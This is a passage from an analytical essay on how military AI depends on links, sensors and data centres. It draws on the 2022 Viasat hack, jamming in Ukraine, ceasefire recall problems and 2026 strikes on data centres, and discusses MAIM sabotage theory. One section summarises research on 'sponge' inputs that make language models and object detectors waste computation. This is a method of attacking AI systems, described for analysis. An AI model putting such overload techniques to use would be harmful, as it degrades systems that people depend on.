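Kunertova counts reversibility among the advantages of electronic warfare, which includes jamming and spoofing. But the table gives recovery times only for the links, not for the systems that depend on them. A drone that crashes during ten minutes of jamming does not recover when the jamming ends. The victim also cannot know in advance how long the jamming will last.

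The experts Kunertova consulted considered damage to undersea cables among the most likely attacks on military AI. In 2026, media linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards hinted at a threat to internet cables in the Persian Gulf, according to Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based abroad.

### The Viasat attack

On 24 February 2022, the morning Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled much of a satellite internet service that Ukraine's armed forces used. The service, whose customers were mostly households and businesses across Europe, ran over KA-SAT, a satellite owned by the American company Viasat.

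Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that at 03:02 UTC a flood of traffic from modems inside Ukraine began to crowd other users off the network. About an hour later, large numbers of modems across much of Europe began to drop out and did not reconnect. The attackers had broken into the part of the network that manages the modems. From there they sent genuine management commands that overwrote data the modems needed to connect.

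The attack disabled most of the active modems in Ukraine, which cut off several thousand customers, and tens of thousands of modems elsewhere in Europe. It did not harm the satellite, and a factory reset could restore a modem. But replacing the modem was often the quickest way to reconnect a customer, and Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by the end of March. Some customers waited weeks for their service to return.

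One side effect of the attack was the disruption of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, according to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*. The turbines kept generating electricity, but their operators could no longer monitor or control them remotely.

The military effect is less clear. *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, Steinbrecher's summary for lawyers, cites a news report in which the Ukrainian official Victor Zhora spoke of a "huge loss in communications". Zhora later told the journalist Kim Zetter that the armed forces had relied mainly on land lines and used the satellite service as a backup, so the loss had mattered less than his remark suggested.

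American officials blamed the Russian military, and sanctions followed. No government treated the attack as an act of war, even though it disrupted services in several NATO countries. It killed nobody, and the attackers may not have intended the disruption outside Ukraine. A government that already expected to be attacked might have been slower to believe that the disruption was unintended.

### Dependence on commercial satellites

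Ukraine then came to rely on Starlink, a network of thousands of small satellites run by the American company SpaceX. Front-line headquarters use it to share drone video and stay in contact. An enemy would have to destroy a great many satellites to open a serious gap in coverage, but all the satellites depend on the same software and company.

On 24 July 2025, a software failure at SpaceX took Starlink down around the world for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, reported that it was down along the entire front. Russia did not cause the outage, but soldiers who lost their connection could not have known that at first.

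SpaceX can also cut off users deliberately. In February 2026 it limited service in Ukraine to registered terminals, which disconnected Russian units that had been using Starlink without permission. The change helped Ukraine, but a company's decisions can also disrupt an army that relies on its network.

Attacking such a network is also risky for the attacker, because it may cut off customers in countries that are not at war. The risk is more serious with some military satellites, because they also serve nuclear forces.

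### Jamming in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine now use jammers down to the level of the company, a unit of perhaps a hundred soldiers. Users told Sweijs and colleagues that "GPS is dead" in contested areas, and one operator recalled losing 15 reconnaissance drones in a day. The operator did not say how many drones the unit flew, so the loss rate is unknown.

Ukraine's counts of incoming Russian drones come closer to measuring how many are stopped by jamming and spoofing. *Russia claims it downed 7 own drones to uphold energy ceasefire* (Fornusek) reports that Ukraine counted 145 attack and decoy drones on the night of 18 March 2025. Ukraine shot down 72, and another 56 disappeared from radar. Ukraine usually credits such disappearances to electronic warfare, but some of the decoys may have run out of fuel. If the counts are right, jamming and spoofing stopped at most 39 per cent of the drones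 that night, and probably fewer.

Small drones at the front have adapted to jamming fairly well. Schwennesen finds in *Eyewitness to war* that Russian forces are much better at drowning signals in noise than at spoofing them, and that interference with control links has not disabled Ukraine's small-drone fleet. Video is more vulnerable. Nearly all first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using the picture from an onboard camera, become useless without it. Russian drones also use Chinese mesh modems, discussed in the Snake Island Institute's *Defense Tech Monthly*. In a mesh, each drone can relay signals for the others, so a jammer has to block several paths instead of one.

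An army can also attack the people at either end of a link. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, reports that Russian forces use drones to find Ukrainian jammers, command posts and drone pilots, then hit them with artillery and bombs. Transmitting can reveal a unit's position, so its crew may have to choose between staying in contact and staying hidden. Russian infantry also depend on links. Groups of two to five soldiers creep forward with radios around their necks while a command post watches them by drone and tells them where to go.

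Some drones avoid jamming by unspooling a fibre-optic cable behind them. The cable limits their range and how they can manoeuvre, and it has become expensive. The Kyiv Independent reported in 2026 that the price of a 50 km spool had risen from about $300 to $2,500, while a complete radio-controlled drone can cost as little as $350. Both sides import most of their cable from China.

Russia and Ukraine have had years to make these adjustments, but a war between the United States and China might not allow that much time. In *How AI Would — and Wouldn't — Factor Into a U.S.-Chinese War*, Stephenson and Fedasiuk (2022) expected China to attack American sensor and communication networks soon after fighting began. They noted that the Chinese military had ordered swarms of drones carrying radar jammers in 2020. American ships and aircraft in the Pacific would also be too far from their headquarters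 to use cables or short-range radio.

### Weapons that work without a link

Another way to counter jamming is to move more decision-making onto the drone itself. Sweijs and colleagues call jamming the main reason for developing AI-enabled drones in Ukraine. Some navigate by camera. Others let a pilot choose a target and then lock on to that part of the image, so they can finish the attack alone if the link fails.

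Longer-range drones use similar software. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes models with a range of 30 to 200 km, such as the American-developed Hornet, that steer semi-autonomously towards a target. Analysts counted 130 strikes by drones in this range class on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. RSIS considers such drones much more resistant to jamming, but the count does not show how often jamming still stops them because it does not include the number of launches.

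This independence makes a weapon harder to recall. Designers of any remotely controlled weapon must decide what it does when it receives no signal. An enemy can defeat a weapon that stops by jamming it, so an army that expects jamming has a strong reason to choose one that carries on, even though nobody can call it back once the link has gone.

A drone with a receiver built for recall orders could still receive them through jamming that destroys its video, because the orders are so short. At the same transmitting power, each bit of a 200-bit order sent over one second carries 10,000 times as much energy as each bit of a video sent at 2 million bits per second. But the receiver would add to the cost of a drone meant to be expendable, and an enemy who captured one and extracted its codes might be able to forge the order.

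The ability to recall a drone matters more on longer flights. A small drone that locks on for its last kilometre may be beyond recall for a minute or less, and a person has already chosen its target. The standard version of the Shahed, the long-range drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, cruises at 185 km/h and needs three hours to reach a target 555 km away. If an army is launching 20 such drones an hour at targets that far away when its government announces an immediate ceasefire, 60 are already in the air. If the army cannot recall them, any that get through the defences will go on hitting targets for up to three hours after the announcement.

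Russia says that it faced a small version of this problem on 18 March 2025. After a phone call with Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin agreed to halt attacks on Ukrainian energy facilities for 30 days. Russia's defence ministry said that seven Russian drones were already flying towards such targets and that Russian forces shot them down, six with a ground-based air-defence system and one with a fighter. Reuters reported that the Kremlin's spokesman gave the same total. If the account is true, Russia had no better way to stop its drones than to destroy them.

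Fornusek's newspaper, *The Kyiv Independent*, could not verify the claim. Ukraine pointed to the 145 drones it had counted that night, and Volodymyr Zelensky said energy facilities and hospitals were among the targets. Russia may have shot down seven drones and still sent others against energy sites. Ukraine could not check where the seven had been heading, so even genuine restraint would have done little to persuade it.

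### Ending a war over broken links

The ceasefire in the Iran war, which the United States and Iran agreed to late on 7 April 2026, raised the same problem on a larger scale. According to The War Zone's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* (2026), at least one American B-52 bomber returned to England with its weapons still under its wings, apparently because commanders had cancelled its mission. Iranian attacks continued. Kuwait reported more than two dozen drones the next day, and a pumping station on a vital Saudi oil pipeline was hit at about 1 p.m.

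Iran had warned that the news would take time to reach its units. In a statement on state media, its new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, ordered all of them to stop firing, according to India TV's *Strikes continue between Israel, Iran despite ceasefire announcement* (2026).

The American and Israeli bombing had probably contributed to the delay. For more than five weeks it had hit many command-and-control sites, destroying links that Iran's leaders now needed to carry out the ceasefire. On 2 April, Iran International reported an Israeli statement that Iranian commanders had moved into mobile posts after losing their fixed ones, and that Israel had then struck a mobile post. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As US Announces Ceasefire with Iran, Pentagon Says Forces Will ‘Stay Ready’* quoted Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, advising Iran to find a "carrier pigeon" to tell its remote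 troops to stop.

Some of the unwanted firing had causes other than broken links. On 1 March Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that an attack on Oman "was not our choice" and described military units as "independent and somehow isolated", acting on general instructions given in advance (Arab Times, *Iran’s military units are acting independently*, 2026). Six days later Iran's president apologised for attacks on neighbouring countries, but the attacks continued. *Iran sends conflicting signals on war* (Gambrell, Mednick and Magdy, 2026) reports that the Revolutionary Guards seemed to be choosing their own targets. However, another member of the ruling council said openly that intense attacks would continue, so Iran's leaders disagreed about what the orders should be.

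A clearer case of defiance came during the ceasefire, when the Guards' naval commanders presumably knew they were contradicting the foreign minister. On 17 April the minister, Araghchi, declared the Strait of Hormuz completely open to commercial ships. The next day the Guards' navy attacked several of them and announced that no vessel could pass, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, April 18, 2026* (2026).

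A government that sees an enemy drone arrive after a ceasefire may not know whether the unit that launched it missed the order to stop, ignored that order or had secret instructions to continue. Patience makes sense if the unit never received the order, but it rewards the enemy government if that government is cheating.

Suppose a government thinks it 70 per cent likely that its enemy has sincerely ordered a halt. With working links, it expects some firing after a sincere order only 5 per cent of the time, and after an insincere one 90 per cent of the time. If firing continues, the probability that the order was sincere falls to

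0.7 × 0.05 / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 11 per cent.

If the links are badly damaged, firing might follow even a sincere order 80 per cent of the time. The same calculation then gives 67 per cent, barely below the initial 70 per cent. A government that underestimates the damage to its enemy's links may therefore mistake silence for treachery. Allowing for the damage avoids this mistake, but lets a dishonest enemy use the damage as an excuse.

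In April 2026 the Americans made allowances for a few late drones. Hegseth said that ceasefires sometimes take time to take hold, and this one survived its first days. Israel and Iran did not trade fire again until June, when both soon appeared to back away, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel and Iran appear to pause strikes after trading fire* (2026). But the Americans were already claiming victory in April and had little reason to resume the war over the drones. The ceasefire would have been less likely to survive a late strike that killed hundreds of people.

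### Orders given in advance

Armed forces coped with slow or missing links long before they had radio. British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans on 8 January 1815, fifteen days after diplomats in Ghent had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not yet crossed the Atlantic. The treaty allowed for such delays at sea. Its second article required each side to return any ships it captured after a set deadline, which ranged from 12 days off the North American coast to 120 days in the most distant waters.

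Modern armies prepare for lost links by delegating command. A commander states the aim in advance, and subordinates decide how to pursue it. Ukraine's battle-management software, DELTA, supports this by giving brigades the same picture of the battlefield as the general staff. On the first day of the invasion, Russian cyber attacks cut communications from the air force's headquarters in Vinnytsia. Ukraine kept fighting and has been adding redundant networks since. Iran also kept fighting after losing its supreme leader and many command posts. Kunertova recommends that NATO rehearse backup ways of passing information and delegate authority for situations that leave no time to ask superiors.

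This record is good evidence that a force won't necessarily collapse when it loses its command links, and a force that expects to survive that loss has less reason to strike before it happens. But its own government may struggle to stop it. Iran's units could fight without new orders, and some kept firing after their leaders had agreed to a ceasefire. A government could make its advance orders expire after, say, 48 hours unless headquarters renews them. But an enemy could then halt the whole force by cutting its links for two days, much as a jammer defeats a drone that stops when it loses its signal.

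Officers who have lost contact with headquarters can still use information from outside the military network. A battery commander may hear a ceasefire announced on state radio, for example, and can hold fire while trying to confirm it. A drone without a recall receiver will continue to its target despite the ceasefire.

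## Paralysing: attacks on computing

An army can have working sensors and links and still lose the use of its AI if the computers running the AI stop. Its analysts then have to sort through all the raw images and signals that the software used to sort for them. In 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine attacked data centres with drones or missiles. The attacks did a lot of damage to banks, broadcasters and internet users, but evidence of their effect on armies is much harder to find.

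### How a data centre fails

A data centre is a building full of servers, with its own power and cooling equipment. Such buildings have averaged about 100,000 square feet (9,300 square metres), according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, and those built for advanced AI can be far larger. Most stand above ground and none can move. An attacker can do damage without hitting the servers. Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf damaged the buildings and cut power, and water from the fire-suppression systems did further harm.

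Servers also stop when they lose power. Backup batteries typically last minutes, long enough to start diesel generators, which run as long as someone delivers fuel. A loss of cooling stops them sooner. Suppose a hall contains 25,000 cubic metres of air, weighing about 30 tonnes, and servers that draw 10 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat. If the air absorbed all that heat, it would warm by 10 degrees in 30 seconds. Metal and concrete absorb some of it too, so operators may have a few minutes before they must shut the servers down. They can restart undamaged servers once cooling returns, but replacing ruined ones may take months.

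A cyber attack can stop the same servers from another continent. Operators control thousands of servers through shared management software, and an intruder who takes it over can shut them down or erase them. The attackers in the Viasat case similarly used legitimate management commands to disable modems. But the intruder usually has to break in well beforehand and may lose access before the attack. An owner who discovers the intruder cannot easily tell whether the aim was to steal secrets or prepare for sabotage. Buchanan, who proposed the AI triad, argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that this ambiguity can make even defensive spying look like a threat.

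Apart from the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, no single attack is likely to stop most of a large country's computing at once. That may be why the experts Kunertova consulted ranked computing as the least vulnerable part of military AI.

### Too much to process

An opponent can also leave the computers running and give them too much to do. Suppose a data centre can process 100 images a second and receives 80. If arrival and processing times vary at random, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time an image spends in the system:

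1 / (100 − 80) = 0.05 seconds.

At 99 images a second, the average time per image rises to 1 / (100 − 99) = 1 second. At 110, the backlog grows by 10 images every second while the flood lasts. After ten minutes, 6,000 images are waiting, and each new one waits a minute to be processed. When arrivals fall back to 80 a second, the centre takes another five minutes to clear the backlog.

By then a mobile launcher may have moved. The opponent can create such a flood by setting out decoys and broadcasting fake signals that the software has to examine. This doesn't require breaking into any system.

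Some inputs also require much more computation than others. In *Sponge Examples* (2021), Shumailov and colleagues designed text that made language models use 10 to 200 times as much energy as normal, and in one test slowed Microsoft's translation service from about a millisecond to six seconds. Image-recognition networks are harder to slow this way because they do nearly the same arithmetic for every picture. But many object detectors then compare their candidate boxes in pairs to remove duplicates, and Shapira and colleagues exploited this step in *Phantom Sponges* (2023) by making detectors produce large numbers of false candidates. Increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 1,000 increases the number of possible pairs from 4,950 to 499,500. Neither team tested a military system. Engineers can limit the time or the number of candidates allowed for each input, but the software may then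 drop a real launcher.

People are easier to overload than computers. If six officers each need two minutes to check a target, they can check 180 an hour. If decoys raise the number of proposed targets to 360 an hour, the officers must halve the time they spend on each or leave half unchecked. Human approval can then become a formality even if the computers are working perfectly.

### Distant data centres and computing on board

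A force that relies on a few large data centres may notice little when it loses the first, then suddenly lose much of its capacity. Suppose three centres share the work equally, each running at 60 per cent of its capacity. If a missile destroys one, the other two can take on its work and run at 90 per cent. By the queueing formula, their responses take four times as long, which users may find tolerable. If a second missile destroys another, the last centre faces 180 per cent of the work it can handle. It must turn away almost half of that work or let the backlog grow without limit.

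A force that computes on its drones and vehicles usually loses capacity one machine at a time. An enemy who shoots down 50 of 1,000 drones leaves 950 that can still recognise a target, and striking a building will not stop them. But identical machines share software, so a single flaw or corrupted update could disable them all. The drones also cannot do the centre's work of merging feeds from a whole theatre and ranking hundreds of targets.

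Most AI-enabled forces need both large data centres to train their models and computers on drones or other equipment to run them. If the data centre is destroyed, the drones can still use the last model they received. That model keeps working until the enemy changes its camouflage, when nobody can retrain the model to recognise the new pattern.

Such a force therefore loses coordination before it loses firepower. Its government has less reason to fear that one strike will disarm it, but its units may keep attacking while knowing less about what the others are doing.

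### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Physical attacks on data centres predate 2026, though that was the first year in which several governments carried them out repeatedly. Microsoft reported in *Defending Ukraine* (2022) that Russia had aimed a cruise missile at a Ukrainian government data centre early in its invasion, so CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) is not quite right to call such attacks "unique to 2026".

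| Date in 2026 | Attack | Confirmed | Claimed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Iran on Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain | Damage to buildings, power and equipment, reported by Amazon | Whether the sites did military work |
| 21 July | Iran on Amazon's site in Bahrain | Extensive damage in satellite images, perhaps from earlier strikes | Iran's claim to have destroyed the site with cruise missiles |
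| From September | Russia on Ukrainian data centres | Centres of at least eight companies damaged or destroyed by 8 October | Russia's claim to have disrupted military communications |
| 8–11 October | Ukraine on three Yandex centres in Russia | Two shut down and one partly disabled, according to Yandex | Any effect on Russia's armed forces |

Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the Emirates before dawn on 1 March, the second day of the war, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026). The strikes started fires and knocked out banking apps. Iran also damaged an Amazon site in Bahrain that month.

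Amazon divides each of its regions into zones so that customers who keep copies of their data in two zones can survive the loss of one. Fires and floods seldom affect both, but an attacker can choose to hit several. In Bahrain the damage spanned multiple zones and exceeded what Amazon had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). On 15 September, six months after the first strikes, the company announced that it could not restore data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had already resumed work elsewhere using backups or data they could still reach.

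Amazon is one of four companies that share a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, and Responsible Statecraft points out that Claude, which American forces used to assess intelligence and identify targets in Iran, runs on Amazon's infrastructure. Neither fact shows that the damaged sites did military work, because Amazon has data centres worldwide. The Pentagon cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres, as Mazol acknowledged, so its most sensitive computing was probably elsewhere. But Iran had no easy way to check. Andrew Reddie, a professor of public policy at Berkeley, told CNN that data centres "don't carry a sticker" to show that they hold military data, and that one site can serve an army and ordinary businesses at once.

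The bombing figures show no clear sign that the March strikes impaired American military AI. American forces hit 1,000 or more targets on the first day and an average of about 325 a day after that. They probably began with a prepared list and had fewer obvious targets left afterwards, which would explain the drop more simply than the strikes on Amazon on the second day.

Fighting resumed in July, and on the 21st Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had fired several cruise missiles at Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain and destroyed it. They called the strike retaliation for an American attack on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Iran also justified the choice of target by citing Amazon's work for American military intelligence. No American or Bahraini official had confirmed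 the attack by the next day, though CNN treated it as fact two weeks later. Amazon's cloud region in Bahrain had been offline for months, so even a successful strike could have had little further effect on its users.

The United States responded to Iran's campaign by attacking an Iranian data centre, CNN reports. This may have been the Bank Sepah centre in Tehran. If so, each side had by then interrupted the other's civilian banking while trying to weaken its military power. Iran had also published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including Google, Microsoft and Palantir sites. In October its security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed. The United Arab Emirates is reportedly reviewing its plans for Stargate UAE, a large AI campus that Iran has threatened by name.

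### Russia and Ukraine

Russian attacks damaged data centres in Kyiv on three consecutive days from 23 September. About 100,000 households had internet problems after the first day's strikes, according to NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026), and the next night Russia destroyed a centre that housed equipment of the hosting company MiroHost. When a strike damaged Datagroup's centre, the company kept its services running from backup sites. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports that Cosmonova had to shut down its centre, which interrupted several television channels.

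Russia's defence ministry said that the data centres processed and transmitted intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces. After strikes on centres run by Omega Telecom and the phone company Kyivstar, it claimed to have disrupted the internet that Ukrainian troops used, according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War instead saw an attempt to damage Ukraine's economy after Russia's offensives had failed. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Russia wanted to interrupt warnings of incoming missiles and drones, according to Ракурс's *Россия ударила по дата-центрам, чтобы прервать уведомления о воздушных угрозах*.

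Oleksandr Fedienko, who heads a parliamentary subcommittee on cybersecurity, said that Ukrainian authorities had seen no evidence of damage to military communications or government networks. He has a reason to play down the damage, and the Russian ministry has a reason to exaggerate it. But his account is more plausible, because Ukraine has thousands of internet providers and several companies had working backups. Ukraine had also prepared for such attacks. Microsoft credited Ukraine's survival in 2022 partly to a quick decision to move government data to data centres elsewhere in Europe.

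Backups abroad make it harder to paralyse an army with a few missiles. But an enemy who still wants to try may have to attack a country that is not at war, which would be horizontal escalation. Russia would risk a war with NATO if it bombed a data centre in Poland or Germany to deprive Ukraine of computing, so it might prefer a cyber attack, which it could deny.

Ukraine answered the strikes on Kyiv by attacking Yandex, the technology company that runs Russia's most popular search engine. Overnight on 8 October, Ukrainian drones set fire to a Yandex data centre in Sasovo, south-east of Moscow, and shut it down. A day later they partly disabled another in the Kaluga region. On 11 October Yandex announced that a third, in Vladimir, had stopped completely. The Vladimir strike disrupted taxi bookings and banking across dozens of Russian cities and three other former Soviet republics, according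 to ABC News' *Ukraine steps up strikes on Russia's tech infrastructure* (2026).

Volodymyr Zelensky described Ukraine's strikes on Yandex data centres as retaliation, telling journalists, "We hit back" (Meduza, *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’*, 2026). This justification does not depend on whether the Russian army used the sites. Yandex plays a large part in Russia's AI development, but that alone does not make its data centres military. No published measurement shows that Russian drones or headquarters worked less well after the strikes. *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) places the attacks in a wider campaign against infrastructure that Russia's largest businesses rely on.

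On the day of the third Yandex strike, Russia's defence ministry announced that its forces had hit more Ukrainian data centres overnight, according to Sputnik's *Russian Forces Hit Data Centers Used by Ukraine's Military* (2026). Russia had been attacking such targets for weeks, so it might have struck that night even without the Yandex strike. Ukraine later hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building, and a server farm of the social network VKontakte. Experts thought repairs to the Russian sites could take months or years, according to Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026). Sputnik's *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026) counted five Russian strikes on data centres in October, but Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and based its count on the ministry's statements.

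Within three weeks, both governments had added data centres to the targets they were openly willing to strike. By RAND's definition this was probably escalation, but it was limited. Nobody was hurt at Sasovo, while the Russian strikes on Pryluky and Kramatorsk that Zelensky discussed in the same remarks killed about 60 people. Leaders may find data centres attractive targets for retaliation, because striking them can do expensive and visible damage without killing many people.

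These two wars do not show that nuclear powers can safely attack each other's computing. Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response to the attack on Yandex, but it lost only payments and taxi bookings, as far as is known, and there is no sign that it lost contact with its forces. Iran and Ukraine have no nuclear weapons, and the United States kept most of its computing far beyond Iran's reach. No strike in either war disabled a major power's command during a crisis with a nuclear equal. Both wars were also already under way, so the victims did not have to work out whether the loss of a data centre meant that a war was about to begin.

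### Sabotaging an AI project before it succeeds

Ukraine's strikes on the Yandex centres may have damaged Russia's future AI more than its army. The centres housed three supercomputers built with American Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia cannot easily replace, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects their loss to set back the country's AI development. An attack meant to slow AI development works differently from one meant to paralyse a force in the field.

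To paralyse a force, an attacker has to stop existing models when soldiers need them. A six-hour interruption may be enough to decide a battle, but it would barely affect a company training a new model over several months, because the company saves its progress regularly and can resume. To prevent the new model, an attacker has to ruin enough hardware to cause a long delay, and do it before training ends, because the owner can then make copies. A model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

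One data centre can both train new models and serve an army, so the victim of an attack may not be able to tell which the attacker meant to disrupt. A strike meant only to delay research could look like the start of a campaign against the army's command.

The best-known theory of such sabotage is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang then led the data company Scale AI. They argue that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks, might dominate its rivals, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone, so rivals would have a strong reason to sabotage the project. They could start with spying and covert cyber attacks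 and, if those failed, openly attack power plants or data centres. A state that expects this response has less reason to race for superintelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position. They want to make it more stable by having governments agree on what would provoke sabotage and how far it might go, and by building data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

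The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing an attack. A government can wait for a nuclear attack before retaliating, but it has to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeds, while it is still guessing how close success is. Suppose it puts the chance of success at *q*, expects sabotage to remove a share *s* of that chance, and would suffer a loss *L* if the rival succeeded. Sabotage, including the risk of war, costs it *C*. It gains from sabotage if

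q × s × L > C.

If L is 100, C is 10 and sabotage would halve the rival's chances, the government gains from acting once it puts *q* above 20 per cent. If the rival spreads its chips over many hidden sites, so that sabotage would cut its chances by only a fifth, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. The rival thus has a reason to disperse its chips, and the government has a reason to strike before the rival finishes.

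Critics doubt that governments could estimate these quantities well enough. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies who count chips and data centres could miss an advance in algorithms or mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one. The first error would prevent sabotage that the theory requires, and the second would cause an unprovoked attack. More spying might reduce both errors, but the other side might take it as preparation for sabotage.

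Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), add that governments may disagree about when a project has become intolerable, or doubt that sabotage would do more than delay it. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the line that triggers sabotage has to be clear, and early enough for rivals to act in time. An early line gives them more time, but it would forbid a lot of research that governments and companies want to do.

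In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr question the comparison with nuclear deterrence and worry that a policy of sabotage could cause the conflict it is meant to prevent. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence does not need perfect information. That is true of nuclear deterrence too, but a nuclear power that is unsure of its rival's plans can usually wait, because it could still retaliate later. A government cannot count on being able to do so if it expects superintelligence to take away its ability to respond.

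The strikes of 2026 support one premise of MAIM, that cheap weapons can put large data centres out of action for months. They do not show whether the threat of sabotage deters anyone. Ukraine did not attack Yandex to prevent superintelligence, and Russia was far behind in AI, by three to five years according to a Kremlin-aligned university. An American attack on a Chinese training centre, or a Chinese attack on an American one, might be the first act of war between two nuclear powers.

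An army that spreads its computing over many sites has less reason to fear a surprise attack, which makes a crisis safer. But if those sites can also train advanced models, rivals can no longer count on stopping a dangerous AI project. This weakens the threat of sabotage that is meant to restrain such projects under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

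## Why dependence may reward the first blow

The strikes on radars and data centres in 2026 came in wars that had already begun. Some strategists fear that dependence on such equipment could also help to start a war. They reason that AI makes an army stronger, but that this strength depends on equipment an enemy can disable, and that disabling it works best early and by surprise. Each side therefore gains by striking first and fears that the other will.

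The best-known version of this argument comes from Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist and former US Air Force officer. In *Digitally-Enabled Warfare*, Schneider (2016) described a capability/vulnerability paradox, in which the digital systems that let an army dominate a battlefield also give its enemies a target worth attacking before the battle starts. In *The Capability/Vulnerability Paradox and Military Revolutions*, Schneider (2019) extended the idea to military revolutions in general and concluded that more centralisation and more dependence on data could make the current one less stable.

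### Stronger, but easier to disable

Schneider illustrates the trade-off with the SA-3, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile system. Its advertised chance of destroying a target is 50 per cent with the original analogue radar and 72 to 99 per cent with a digital upgrade. The upgraded radar is easier to operate and can receive data on targets that other sensors have found. But an enemy can attack its software and network connections, and a crew trained only on its clear displays may not understand radar well enough to notice false data.

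How much this matters depends on what the crew can do when the network fails. Schneider calls a force digitally enabled if it fights better with its networks but can manage without them, and digitally dependent if it cannot. In 2016 Schneider thought few countries, if any, were fully dependent, but the United States, Britain and increasingly China were moving that way. The American F-35 fighter, for example, relied on a networked maintenance system, whereas crews of other aircraft kept manual logs. US Navy testers broke into the system undetected. An enemy who did the same could ground a fleet of F-35s if nobody had kept manual records.

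People can easily overstate how much an army loses when it loses its AI. The SA-3 figures are advertising claims, and Maven's contribution to the bombing of Iran remains unclear. If the software adds little, an enemy gains little by disabling it. The argument for striking first therefore holds only if military AI is about as useful as its sellers claim.

Two Chinese scholars, Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), dispute the idea that AI makes armies fragile. In *The Influence of AI Technology on the Form of War*, they argue that AI makes unmanned weapons cheaper and lets units work in loose networks that have no fixed centre and are more flexible and harder to destroy. They conclude that AI strengthens the great powers' conventional deterrence and leaves nuclear stability intact. Their argument applies better to a swarm of cheap drones than to a headquarters whose staff all share one live map.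 Schneider also thinks that centralisation adds to the danger, so the disagreement is partly about which kind of army governments will build. So far they are building both centralised systems, such as Maven, and dispersed ones, such as Ukraine's drones.

### Why an early blow works better

When an attack comes as a surprise, the enemy's radars are in their usual places and its backup links are untested. Once the enemy is on alert, it moves what it can and searches its networks for intruders, who may then lose their access. An attacker who strikes first can also send in its main force during the confusion. Russia had this opportunity when it disabled Viasat's modems on the morning it invaded Ukraine.

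Surprise matters much more for attacks on mobile radars and command posts, and for cyber attacks that rely on a flaw the owner could repair, than for attacks on data centres, which cannot move. Russia and Ukraine were still hitting each other's data centres more than four years into their war.

Some Chinese writers think that every advantage now passes very quickly. A forum page in *PLA Daily* (2021), for example, estimated that the time from observing a target to acting on it fell from about three days in the Gulf War of 1991 to ten minutes in the Iraq war of 2003, and that drones made it almost instantaneous in the fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. The figures are rough, but an officer who believes them will not want to wait to attack.

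Schneider argues that both sides have a reason to strike early. The weaker side expects to lose to a networked enemy, so it has to damage the network before that enemy can use it. The stronger side fights badly without its network, so despite its advantage it is tempted to destroy the weapons that threaten the network. Schneider compares this with Japan in 1941, when an American oil embargo threatened to immobilise the Japanese navy. That threat was a major reason for the decision to attack Pearl Harbor.

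The comparison is imperfect because Japan expected to run short of oil over months, whereas a networked army fears losing its network within hours. A government starts a preventive war because it expects to fight later on worse terms, and a pre-emptive war because it thinks the enemy is about to attack. Pearl Harbor was closer to prevention. Schneider's paradox is mainly about pre-emption, although a government that watches its rivals get better at attacking networks might be tempted by prevention too.

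### The burglar downstairs

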